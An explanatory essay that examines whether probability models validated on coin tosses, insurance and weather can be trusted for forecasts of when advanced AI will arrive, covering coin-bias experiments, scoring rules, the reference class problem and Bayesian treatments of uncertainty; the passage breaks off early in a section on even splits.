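# Can Probability Models That Work for Coin Flips Be Trusted for the Arrival of Advanced AI?

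## Why can a probability be trusted for a coin flip?

Probability is the mathematics of uncertain events. It gives each event a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) and has rules for combining those numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, games of chance in seventeenth-century France inspired the subject, and letters between Pierre de Fermat and Blaise Pascal started it. Insurers, weather services and engineers now use probability every day, and they have long records to check their figures against.

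People also use probability where no such record exists. Forecasters publish probabilities that advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most or all of the work that people do, will arrive by a given year. Critics reply that probability's success with coins and insurance claims does not support these forecasts. To judge the dispute, we need to know what the success with coins consists of. The coin is the textbook case of chance, and statisticians have tested it thoroughly enough to find a small bias.

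### Rules, models and numbers

"Probability" can mean a set of rules, a model that applies those rules to real things, or a single number that someone quotes. A reason to trust one of these is often not a reason to trust another.

The rules of probability are pure mathematics. Andrey Kolmogorov, a Russian mathematician, gave them their standard form in 1933. No probability is negative, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. No experiment with a coin could refute these rules, just as no experiment with apples could refute addition. But the rules do not determine how likely heads is. Giving heads 50% and tails 50% obeys them, and so does giving heads 90% and tails 10%. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a number from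 0 to 1. Credences that obey the rules are called coherent, but they can still be badly wrong.

A probability model is a set of assumptions about how outcomes arise that people use to calculate probabilities. It applies the rules of probability to something in the world, so it can be false. A probability, such as 50% for heads on the next toss, may come from a model or from someone's judgment without an explicit model. One toss cannot show whether 50% was right.

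### What the number means

The oldest interpretation of probability is based on equally likely outcomes. A coin has two matching faces and nothing favours either, so each gets a probability of one half. The statistician Philip Stark (2022) points out in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* that this reasoning fails for a tossed thumbtack, which can land point up or point down but has no symmetry from which to work out how likely each is.

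Even for a coin, calling outcomes "equally likely" makes an assumption about physics. In *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, Mahadevan and Yong (2011) retell a story in which the mathematician John von Neumann was asked how thick a coin must be to land on its edge one time in three. He answered 0.354 times the diameter, which is correct if every orientation of the coin in space is equally likely. But a real coin spinning end over end cannot reach every orientation, because it must conserve angular momentum. Its orientations lie on a circle, and if all points on that circle are equally likely, the thickness is about 0.577 times the diameter. Mahadevan and Yong tossed thick coins and confirmed the larger figure. Both calculations assume equal likelihood, so choosing between them requires knowing how the coin moves.

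Under the frequency interpretation, the probability of heads is the value that the share of heads would approach as a coin is tossed more and more times. This definition works for anything people can repeat, such as tossing a thumbtack, but it is hard to apply to events that happen only once. Stark asks whether anyone could repeat the next 50 years over and over, even in principle, to find the fraction in which a great earthquake strikes San Francisco Bay.

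On the degree-of-belief reading, 50% means the speaker expects heads exactly as strongly as tails. This reading can be applied to anything. Stark's lecture notes *P-values, Probability, Priors, Rabbits, Quantifauxcation, and Cargo-Cult Statistics* include three test cases from the statistician Lucien Le Cam: whether the ancient mathematician Eudoxus had larger feet than Euclid, whether a fair coin will land heads, and whether a digit of pi too far out for anyone to compute is a 7. A person can have a degree of belief about each, but only the coin has a frequency that anyone could measure.

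For a coin, the three readings of probability agree on 50%, which is part of why the figure feels so secure. Under all three, though, the figure still has to be tested. *Statistical Models and Causal Inference* (Freedman, 2009) observes that the two rival schools of statistics disagree about what probability means but both face the problem of validation, which means checking a method's predictions against outcomes not used to build it.

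### The coin as a tested model

In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, statisticians Richard Berk and David Freedman (2001) criticised social researchers who apply formulas meant for random samples to whatever data are available. They argued that these researchers make "substantial empirical commitments", meaning claims about how the world produced the data. Stark applies the idea to coins. Anyone who treats a toss as random has made predictions that future tosses can contradict.

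The fair-coin model assumes that each toss lands either heads or tails, that the chance of heads is always one half, and that the tosses are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances on the next. (Some statisticians start from a weaker condition, exchangeability, which is the judgment that reordering the tosses wouldn't change their joint probability.) The three assumptions together imply that every possible sequence of a given length is equally likely.

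In *n* tosses, the model predicts *n*/2 heads on average, with a typical scatter (the standard deviation) of √*n*/2. For 10,000 tosses, that means 5,000 heads, give or take 50, and a total within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time. The mathematician John Kerrich tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads, which is within that range. The statistician Karl Pearson had earlier made 24,000 tosses, and his result was 12 away from an even split, well within the standard deviation of 77.

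The total number of heads doesn't show whether the tosses are independent. A sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails for 100 tosses has exactly 50 heads, but nobody would think it was random. It has 100 runs, or unbroken stretches of one face, while the model predicts about 50, give or take 5. The model also predicts that about four in five series of 100 tosses will contain a run of six or more.

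Physics also helps explain why the model works. A coin's motion follows Newton's laws, and chance enters through the hand that flips it. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) described a mechanical flipper that Harvard engineers built for the statistician Persi Diaconis. When the machine launched a coin in exactly the same way, the coin landed the same way. People can't repeat a flip so precisely, and in 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller worked out why their small variations produce even odds. On a map of all possible launches, with upward speed on one axis and spin on the other, the launches that land heads and those that land tails form alternating stripes. The stripes get thinner as speed and spin increase, so a person's variations spread evenly over many stripes of both kinds. As Mahadevan and Yong explain, Keller's result holds for an ideal coin that spins exactly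 end over end, and it becomes exact only as speed and spin grow without limit.

### How the model failed

Real coins wobble, so Diaconis, with Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery, extended the analysis to coins whose axis of spin is tilted. They found that every such toss favours the side that started up. In the extreme case, a coin thrown flat turns like a plate, never flips over, and must land as it began. Ordinary tosses fall between that and Keller's ideal. The team filmed tossed coins, calculated their axes of spin, and put the chance of landing on the starting side at about 51%, as Science News reported in 2004.

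None of the famous older experiments could confirm or refute this, mostly because the people tossing had not recorded which side started up. Two Berkeley students, Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku, later made 20,000 tosses each and recorded the starting side. Larwood's coin landed as it had started 10,231 times, and Ku's did so 10,014 times. A fair coin could easily produce Ku's total but would rarely produce one as far from 10,000 as Larwood's.

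Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, reported in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*. Forty-eight people filmed themselves making 350,757 flips with 44 types of coin. For each series of about 100 flips, they picked the first starting side at random, then caught the coin in the hand, noted the result, and began the next toss from whichever side had landed up. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%, with a 95% interval from 50.6% to 50.9%. That is about 2,700 more than an even split, and the standard deviation under the fair-coin model is only about 300. In 10,000 tosses, the same bias would produce about 77 extra same-side landings against a standard deviation of 50, and few people would notice.

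Individual rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, and the bias shrank as people practised, perhaps because they learned to toss with less wobble. When Bartoš and colleagues left out the four people with the highest rates, the overall rate fell to 50.6%. Everyone tossing also knew the hypothesis, so someone could have steered the coins. The team thinks this unlikely, given the videos and the close match with the predicted 51%, but does not rule it out.

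Heads came up in 50.0% of the tosses, but the tosses were not independent. Each one began from the side on which the last had landed, so a bias toward the starting side made results repeat slightly more than half the time. For a bettor who cannot see the starting side, 50% is still the best estimate. The team estimates that a bettor who can see it would gain about $16 over a thousand one-dollar bets, which is more than a casino's edge at blackjack and less than its edge at roulette.

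The model was wrong but still useful, and the test showed roughly how wrong it was. A failure of independence can do more harm in other cases. Berk and Freedman imagined probation officers who become stricter after citing someone for a violation. The chance of a citation is 50% if the previous case led to one and 10% if it did not. An analyst who finds 17 citations in 100 cases and assumes independence will report a standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, of 3.8 percentage points, when the correct figure is 5.8. If the officers instead compare each case with a similar one among the last four, the correct figure rises to 6.2, and the link between neighbouring cases becomes so weak that the analyst would probably miss it.

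Freedman later showed that this difficulty is general, because no statistical test can have real power against every possible form of dependence. Confidence in the coin therefore has to rest on knowing the mechanism as well as on the tosses. Earlier tosses don't change the coin, so one can affect the next only through the person tossing, who may start with a particular side up or have learned to control the toss, and the fault turned up in those places.

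### What made the test possible

Four features of the coin allowed all this checking.

People know the possible outcomes of a coin flip in advance, and they partly enforce that list. In the experiment by Bartoš and colleagues, when someone failed to catch the coin, the toss didn't count and the person tossed again.

The mechanism is stable. The coin and gravity stay the same from one toss to the next, and the only drift found, a practice effect, was slow and small. If the mechanism changes, past results are no longer a reliable guide. Diaconis told Science News that a penny spun on its edge lands tails about 80% of the time, because the extra metal on the head side shifts its centre of mass. Thousands of successful tests support the 50% figure for tossing, but applying it to spinning the same coin would be badly wrong.

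A coin can be tossed many times, and without those repeats the bias would have stayed hidden. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, one of the experimenters, recalls in Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started* that Diaconis's team thought a proper test would need about 250,000 tosses. A toss also takes only half a second, so a person can make thousands in a weekend and correct a bad model the week after.

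Daily weather forecasting and car insurance also have these features to a fair degree. Transfer means using a method in a setting that differs from the one where people validated it. The argument over transfer to the arrival of advanced AI depends on the degree to which that case shares these features.

### Grading a forecast

Anyone with enough results can grade a forecaster without knowing how the forecasts were made. One standard is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

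Calibration alone is easy to achieve, because someone who says 50% before every coin toss will stay calibrated. Scoring rules, which are formulas that grade a probability forecast once the outcome is known, provide a stricter test. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score, in the form used here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better for both.

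Suppose it rains on ten days out of twenty. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Another says 90% on ten of the days, nine of which are wet, and 10% on the other ten, one of which is wet. A third divides the days the same way but says 99% and 1%.

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | Yes | 0.250 | 0.693 |
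| 90% or 10% | Yes | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 99% or 1% | No | 0.098 | 0.470 |

The 90%-or-10% forecaster scores best because their forecasts are both calibrated and informative. The 99%-or-1% forecaster is overconfident. On each of the two days when the outcome they considered 99% likely didn't happen, they get a Brier penalty of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a logarithmic penalty of 4.6, on a scale with no maximum. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic penalty. Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, which is why statisticians prefer these rules to cruder measures.

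Scores need a large sample behind them, just as the coin model did. Someone who knows about the same-side bias and says 50.8% will beat someone who says 50%, but only by about 0.00006 on the average Brier score, and over a few hundred tosses luck will outweigh that difference.

### Risk and uncertainty

A century ago, economists were already worrying about cases that such methods can't handle. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight used "risk" only for chances that people can measure, either by symmetry, as with dice, or from records, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike others to be grouped with them, and he thought most important business decisions were of this kind. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes argued that some probabilities have no numerical value. In a 1937 article, he wrote "We simply do not know" about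 matters such as the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, which he contrasted with roulette.

Deep uncertainty is the current term for a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes. People also disagreed about the right model for coin flips, but only by one percentage point, and 350,757 tosses largely settled the question.

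## What is the argument that success with coins does not carry over to AI?

Nobody uses the fair-coin model to predict advanced AI. What forecasters take from coins, insurance and weather is a more general confidence that it makes sense to put a number on an uncertain event. Critics say past successes justify that confidence only for events like the ones people have tested. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

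1. A method of producing probabilities deserves trust only after people have validated it in some domain.
2. The trust extends only to domains that are similar in the ways that matter.
3. The arrival of advanced AI lacks the features that made validation possible for coins.
4. Nobody has validated the methods separately on the arrival of advanced AI.
5. Therefore, the probabilities that these methods give for it do not yet deserve trust.

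Even if this conclusion is correct, the rules of probability still apply to credences about AI, as they do to those about any other subject. A particular forecast may also be right even though its method is untested.

The spun penny shows why similarity matters. The coin and the possible outcomes are the same as in a toss, but a different process produces the result.

The features that made the coin testable are weak or missing for advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasters disagree about what would count as its arrival. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or far from it,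 depending on what is in the other 20%. The process that would produce AGI isn't stable either, partly because forecasts can affect it. An optimistic forecast may speed up the work by attracting money and talent. Moore's law similarly began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the chip industry planned around. AGI can also arrive for the first time only once, perhaps many years after the forecast, so forecasters have no series of results to learn from.

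A forecast that AGI would arrive by a year now past can already be counted as wrong, but nobody can grade forecasters properly on AGI until it arrives. Forecasters also can't assume that a good record on other questions carries over to AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will score above 90% on a certain test by a certain date, but badly calibrated on when AI will match human abilities in general.

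### Past cases

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a detailed version of the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Their subject is the risk of human extinction from AI, not the date when advanced AI will arrive. They write that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past data, theory or personal judgment, and they argue that all three fail for extinction risk.

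An insurer prices car insurance using the accident records of a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as drivers in the same city. Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a spectrum according to how closely the process behind them resembles the one behind the past cases. Coin tosses are at one end, where past experience is a very reliable guide. Car accidents come next. The estimated risk might vary by about 20% depending on the choice of past data, which is accurate enough for an insurer.

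Geopolitical events are further along the spectrum. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the eurozone, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that one could still compare the case to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. Extinction from AI is at the far end. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it. They stress that AI differs from the other cases in degree, not in kind.

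Even in ordinary cases, no rule picks out the correct reference class, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a scout and a Canadian. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 33% based on the Canadians and 10% based on the scouts. Canadian scouts would be the obvious class to use, but Alfred is the only one, so there is nobody else in that class to base an estimate on.

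Insurers have the same problem, but it does them less harm because they make so many predictions. Suppose two models fit an insurer's past data equally well but disagree about many customers. The insurer can pick out all the customers to whom the first model gives a clearly higher risk and see how many make a claim. If the first model predicted 30% on average, the second predicted 20%, and 29% make a claim, the second model is wrong about that group and the insurer can correct it. Roth and Tolbert show that repeating this step removes any large disagreement that affects many customers. The method can't settle a disagreement about a single customer or, for the same reason, about a single event such as the arrival of advanced AI.

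With AI, almost any probability can be reached by choosing different past cases. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, shows this with two estimates of the risk of human extinction. People have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But a more intelligent species has arisen among our ancestors about a dozen times, by Alexander's count, and each time it wiped out its less intelligent predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. We can't put much trust in either figure without an argument for using those cases.

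The same thing happens when people predict how fast AI will develop. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace disagreements about whether AI will transform society to beliefs about the history of technology. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal output doubled, took this as a general law of technological progress, and predicted that the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but he thinks each one gives way to a steeper successor. From the whole series, he predicts that human and machine intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s. Given the same data about AI so far, someone who sees today's AI as a single technology will expect a plateau, while someone who sees it as part of Kurzweil's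 series will expect progress to speed up.

### Theory and the asteroid example

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be this exact because he has worked out that the suspect is looking for a jewel inside one of six busts, and he treats the rest of the suspect's behaviour as predictable.

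A real-world example is an asteroid impact large enough to threaten human survival. Nobody has observed one, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. From these they work out how the frequency of impacts falls as energy rises, and they extend that relationship to larger impacts. They then use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few physical assumptions to calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky for a long period and ruin global agriculture. They estimate the risk from the frequency of impacts above that threshold.

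Suppose, for illustration, that impacts of a certain energy happen once a year, that each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts ten times rarer, and that the dangerous energy is a million times greater. That is six tenfold increases, so a dangerous impact happens about once in a million years. If each increase made impacts only eight times rarer, it would happen about once in 260,000 years. Because a modest error in the rate of decline leads to an almost fourfold error in the answer, it helps to have thousands of small impacts from which to measure that rate. Small impacts can't show that the same rate continues all the way up to the largest ones, so scientists rely on physics for that.

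Extrapolation, meaning prediction outside the conditions the data cover, is therefore not always a mistake. A large impact has far worse consequences than a small one, but the processes that produce them are similar enough that evidence about one can inform predictions about the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no equivalent of the physical models used to estimate asteroid risk, because the unknowns concern technological progress and governance. Some forecasters do model AGI's arrival, by estimating how much computation the human brain performs and assuming that AGI will need about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor call these assumptions "far more tenuous" than the ones about asteroids, and add that they don't address loss of control. A commenter on their essay noticed another difference. People don't cause asteroids, so scientists can estimate the danger first and consider deflection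 afterwards. The companies that build AI also try to make it controllable, so it is hard to say what the risk would be if nobody tried to reduce it.

### Personal judgment

Without past data or theory, a forecaster has only judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think judgment still has to draw on past cases or some theory, but lets the forecaster avoid explaining how.

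In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasts of extinction from AI differed by a factor of 100 or more. When a large survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The people at the two extremes can't both be right, but close agreement wouldn't validate the estimates either. The same study put the survey's question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Nobody has checked the models' estimates or the researchers' against outcomes.

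Averaging many guesses works well when their errors cancel out. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI researchers' errors do, because people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to enter the field.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't replace an explanation of an estimate. They imagine someone who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe it. The example is persuasive partly because an alien landing seems so unlikely. If the same person gave a 40% chance of a banking crisis, many people would take the forecast somewhat seriously, so skill seems to carry over to some degree. But nobody has measured how much of it carries over from elections to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that people could hardly ever use a track record to identify a forecaster who overestimates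 rare risks.

The argument also draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that a risk estimate must allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken. No model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so the final figure always includes some guesswork. Estimates for asteroids and coins include guesswork too, but it makes up a much smaller share of them.

### From extinction to arrival

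Narayanan and Kapoor object only to the use of extinction estimates in public policy. They don't mind if academics make such forecasts, or if companies find them helpful. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects. Milestones are neither unique nor rare, so a forecaster can build a track record on them.

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little. The question defined parity by scores on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and in their view exam results don't even predict whether AI will replace workers. A question about AI that can do most or all work would matter much more, but its answer would be harder to agree on.

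Their argument is therefore somewhat weaker when applied to the arrival of advanced AI. Forecasters of arrival don't have to distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, and they can test their forecasts on earlier milestones. But they still have to extrapolate from those milestones to AI that can do most work, and predicting the milestones correctly does not validate the assumptions behind that extrapolation.

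*Against AGI Timelines*, an essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, argues against forecasting when advanced AI will arrive. In Landau-Taylor's summary, the history of technology shows that "you can't time things like this". For example, early spaceflight engineers proposed some designs that people later built and many that nobody has built. A critic replied that the unbuilt designs would have been ruinously expensive, and that people knew this at the time.

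Even if Landau-Taylor is right about the history, it supports wide uncertainty rather than a late date. A reader who mostly agreed with the essay made this point, noting that Landau-Taylor considers the arguments for long timelines just as sketchy as those for short ones. The reader would not call someone overconfident merely for giving AGI a better than 80% chance of arriving within ten years. That charge assumes a default forecast that AGI will probably take longer, and that people need special confidence to depart from it. "There is no default!" the reader wrote. This seems right, and it means that someone who confidently expects AGI to be far away has to give reasons too. But if people are bad at predicting when technologies will arrive, that is a reason to doubt any confident forecast, including the 80% one.

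### Uncertainty in both directions

Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the argument that AI will be fine because nobody knows what it will do, and he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of making it. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, and that people should go ahead with AI. In reply, Alexander imagines that astronomers have spotted an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. People would have no past cases to judge it by, but that would not be a reason to think they were safe.

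Readers made a similar complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be confident about what would increase the risk if it is so hard to estimate.

Part of their answer is that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it owes those companies an explanation, which can't rest on a probability that nobody can justify. People who call for restrictions must therefore defend their probabilities, and they bear more of the burden of proof than people who oppose restrictions.

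Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and recommended policies that would help however AI turns out, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They call the general approach resilience, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they contrast it with "the false comfort of prediction". But they admit that this approach leaves some choices open. Wide access to powerful AI models could make society more resilient if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could be dangerous if AI becomes superintelligent. It is hard to see how a government could decide whether to allow such access without some view of which outcome is more likely.

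### What numbers add to words

Defenders of forecasting also argue that stating probabilities can be useful even if they are inaccurate. Words such as "unlikely" and "negligible" mean different things to different people. Two people may both call a risk small without realizing that one means 2% and the other means one in a million.

Putting numbers on beliefs can also show what would change someone's mind. Suppose a worried person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10%, and a sceptic puts it at one in a million. They also estimate the chance of a possible warning sign, an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The worried person says 80%, and the sceptic says 1%. Under the rules of probability, learning that an event has happened can raise a person's credence to at most its old value divided by the probability they gave the event. So the attack could raise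 the worried person's estimate of extinction risk to at most 12.5%, and the sceptic's to at most one in 10,000, a hundredfold increase. They would still disagree about extinction, but the attack would have surprised only the sceptic, who would have good reason to reconsider the beliefs behind the 1%.

Published probabilities also leave a record. On Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. The invasion began on 24 February. That question took about ten weeks to settle, but a question about when advanced AI will arrive could take decades. Until then, the useful part of the record will be forecasts of milestones.

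Clear communication and a public record are good reasons to state a probability. They are not evidence that the probability is right.

### How much the argument proves

The most modest conclusion people draw from the argument is that the numbers are unvalidated. This requires the premises that nobody has tested the methods on the arrival of advanced AI (premise 4) and that trust extends only to similar domains (premise 2), so forecasters cannot rely on a track record from elsewhere. The missing features (premise 3) explain why the methods are hard to validate. Sarma and colleagues accept that forecasts of specific dates have no track record but still see a use for forecasting. They recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on how likely it is.

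The four premises together do not establish the stronger conclusion that the numbers should not guide policy, because governments often have to act on untested judgments. That conclusion also needs a premise about what policy requires, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that a government must be able to justify restrictions to people who reasonably disagree. Someone who rejects that principle, or who thinks a decision not to restrict AI needs just as much justification, can accept the rest of their case and still use the numbers.

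The strongest conclusion is that these probabilities are meaningless. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, records the argument that a valid probability requires prior occurrences and a known mechanism, so nobody can validly assign one to an AI catastrophe. This argument replaces premise 1, which is about trust, with a much more demanding premise about what makes a probability valid at all. The new premise would also have ruled out assigning any probability to Greece leaving the eurozone in 2015, since no country had left before. Narayanan and Kapoor don't go this far. They describe their objection as empirical rather than one of principle, and they allow that forecasts of extinction from AI could in theory become reliable enough to use.

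## Does 50% mean the same for a coin as for an event nobody understands?

If a forecaster gives a tossed coin a 50% chance of landing heads and advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2040, the rules of probability treat the two numbers identically. But the coin estimate rests on physics and hundreds of thousands of tosses, while the AI estimate may be little more than a guess. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether a single number can express that difference, and about what to use if it can't.

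Trust in a 50% probability should depend on how much evidence supports it, not on whether the event is random, like a coin flip, or merely unknown, as some suggest the date of AI's arrival is. Statisticians call uncertainty about a chance process "aleatory" and uncertainty about facts that someone could know "epistemic". The same coin can involve either kind. An essay in Scientific American considers a coin that has already landed but is still out of sight. The uncertainty is now only epistemic, and most people hesitate before grudgingly repeating "50–50". They are right to repeat it, because the evidence about coins hasn't changed.

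### The boxer and the wrestler

In 2006 the statistician Andrew Gelman published an example that compares the two kinds of 50%. He recalls in *The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip, again* that he devised it around 1988 in discussions with Augustine Kong. The world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler, and someone tosses a fair coin. We know a great deal about the coin and nothing about how such a fight would go. A witness to both then tells us only that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. What are the chances now that the coin landed heads, and that the boxer won?

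Ordinary Bayesian analysis starts with a credence for every possibility, called a prior, and updates it on new information using the rules of probability. Let *p* be the boxer's chance of winning. If the coin and the fight don't affect each other, "heads and boxer" has probability *p*/2 before the report, and "tails and wrestler" has probability (1 − *p*)/2. These add up to 1/2. The report rules out everything else, so the new probability of heads is *p*/2 divided by 1/2, which is *p*. The boxer's chance is also *p*, because the boxer now wins in exactly the cases where the coin lands heads. Someone with no reason to favour either fighter sets *p* at 1/2, and both chances stay at 1/2. You can't tell from these numbers that one half came from knowledge of the coin and the other from ignorance about the fighters.

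A second treatment lets *p*, the probability for the fight, lie anywhere from 0 to 1. But the chance of heads after the report equals *p*, so it can also lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Although we began with a coin we knew to be fair, Gelman concluded that on this analysis "we can say nothing at all about the coin flip".

The third treatment uses belief functions, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. A belief function can give probability to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them. Gong and Meng work through the example in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*. Half the probability goes to the set "heads, and either fighter wins" and half to "tails, and either fighter wins". Dempster's rule for updating removes the outcomes that the report excludes and leaves each set's probability on whatever remains. The first set shrinks to "heads and boxer"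 and the second to "tails and wrestler", each with probability 1/2, so the boxer's chance goes from completely unknown to exactly 1/2.

| Treatment | Heads, before | Boxer, before | Heads, after | Boxer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes, even prior | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Range for the fight | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Belief functions | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The exact 1/2 in the last row is suspicious, because Dempster's rule would also have produced 1/2 if the witness had said the results differed. If either report leads to 1/2, the probability arguably should have been 1/2 before the witness reported anything.

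Dempster's rule makes more sense if the witness somehow knew that the coin decides the fight. Gong and Meng point out that the witness's report may mean this, or it may mean that the witness saw both events and noticed that the results happened to match. If the coin decides the fight, the boxer's chance really is 1/2. If the results just happened to match, the report gives us no such reason to call the fight even. Shafer argued in 1985 that people can't interpret an update properly without a protocol, which specifies what they could have learned as well as what they did learn, and the words "the results matched" don't supply one.

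One of Gelman's readers, Mike Grosskopf, defended the Bayesian answer by separating who won from how good the boxer's chances had been. Suppose we consider every value of *p*, the boxer's chance of winning, equally likely. The coin and the fight had a 50% chance of matching whatever *p* was, so learning that they matched gives us no information about *p*. Learning that the boxer won does, and it would raise our credence in the boxer winning a rematch from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas learning that a fair coin landed heads would leave our credence in heads on the next toss at 1/2. So Bayesian analysis does distinguish the two 50% probabilities, but only in how they change with later evidence.

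### How the two halves respond to evidence

O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. People who share that view can use this difference in response to explain how one 50% can be better supported than another. Philosophers call a credence resilient if new evidence moves it only a little. (This has nothing to do with resilience as a policy for AI.)

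Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, measure resilience with a standard model of repeated trials, each of which ends in success or failure. The success rate is fixed but unknown, and a person's prior for it is a beta distribution, written Beta(*α*, *β*). The two parameters work like imaginary past results, with *α* successes and *β* failures. After *n* real trials with *r* successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

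(*α* + *r*) / (*α* + *β* + *n*).

The larger *α* + *β* is, the more resilient the credence.

The priors Beta(1000, 1000) and Beta(1, 1) both give a 50% chance of success on the first trial. After five successes in a row, the first gives 1005/2005, or about 0.501, and the second gives 6/7, or about 0.857. After five failures instead, they give about 0.499 and 0.143. The first prior suits someone who has watched a coin for years, and the second suits someone who knows nothing about the success rate.

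But the 2,000 imaginary trials need not correspond to anything real. A stubborn person who has never seen the coin can adopt Beta(1000, 1000) too. Resilience therefore measures how firmly someone holds a credence, not whether their evidence justifies holding it that firmly.

It also matters whether different people's evidence overlaps. In an example from Babic and colleagues, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses and Beatrice has seen 3 in 10, so both estimate 30%. If both go by the observed frequency, five more tosses that all land heads move Ahmed to 33% and Beatrice to 53%. Before those extra tosses, they have seen 110 tosses between them if they watched different ones, but only 100 if Beatrice's ten were among Ahmed's. Similarly, a hundred AI forecasters who have all read the same few reports have much less evidence between them than a hundred who have each read different ones.

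Forecasters won't see five successes in a row with advanced AI, but they can show how resilient their credences are by saying in advance how they would respond to news. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of advanced AI before 2040, which would rise to 80% if AI passed a certain milestone by 2030 and fall to 30% if it didn't. To be coherent, they must give the milestone a 40% chance, because 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%.

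### Where an even split comes from

The 50% for the boxer came from splitting belief evenly between two possibilities because no evidence favoured either. The result of an even split depends on how someone lists the possibilities.

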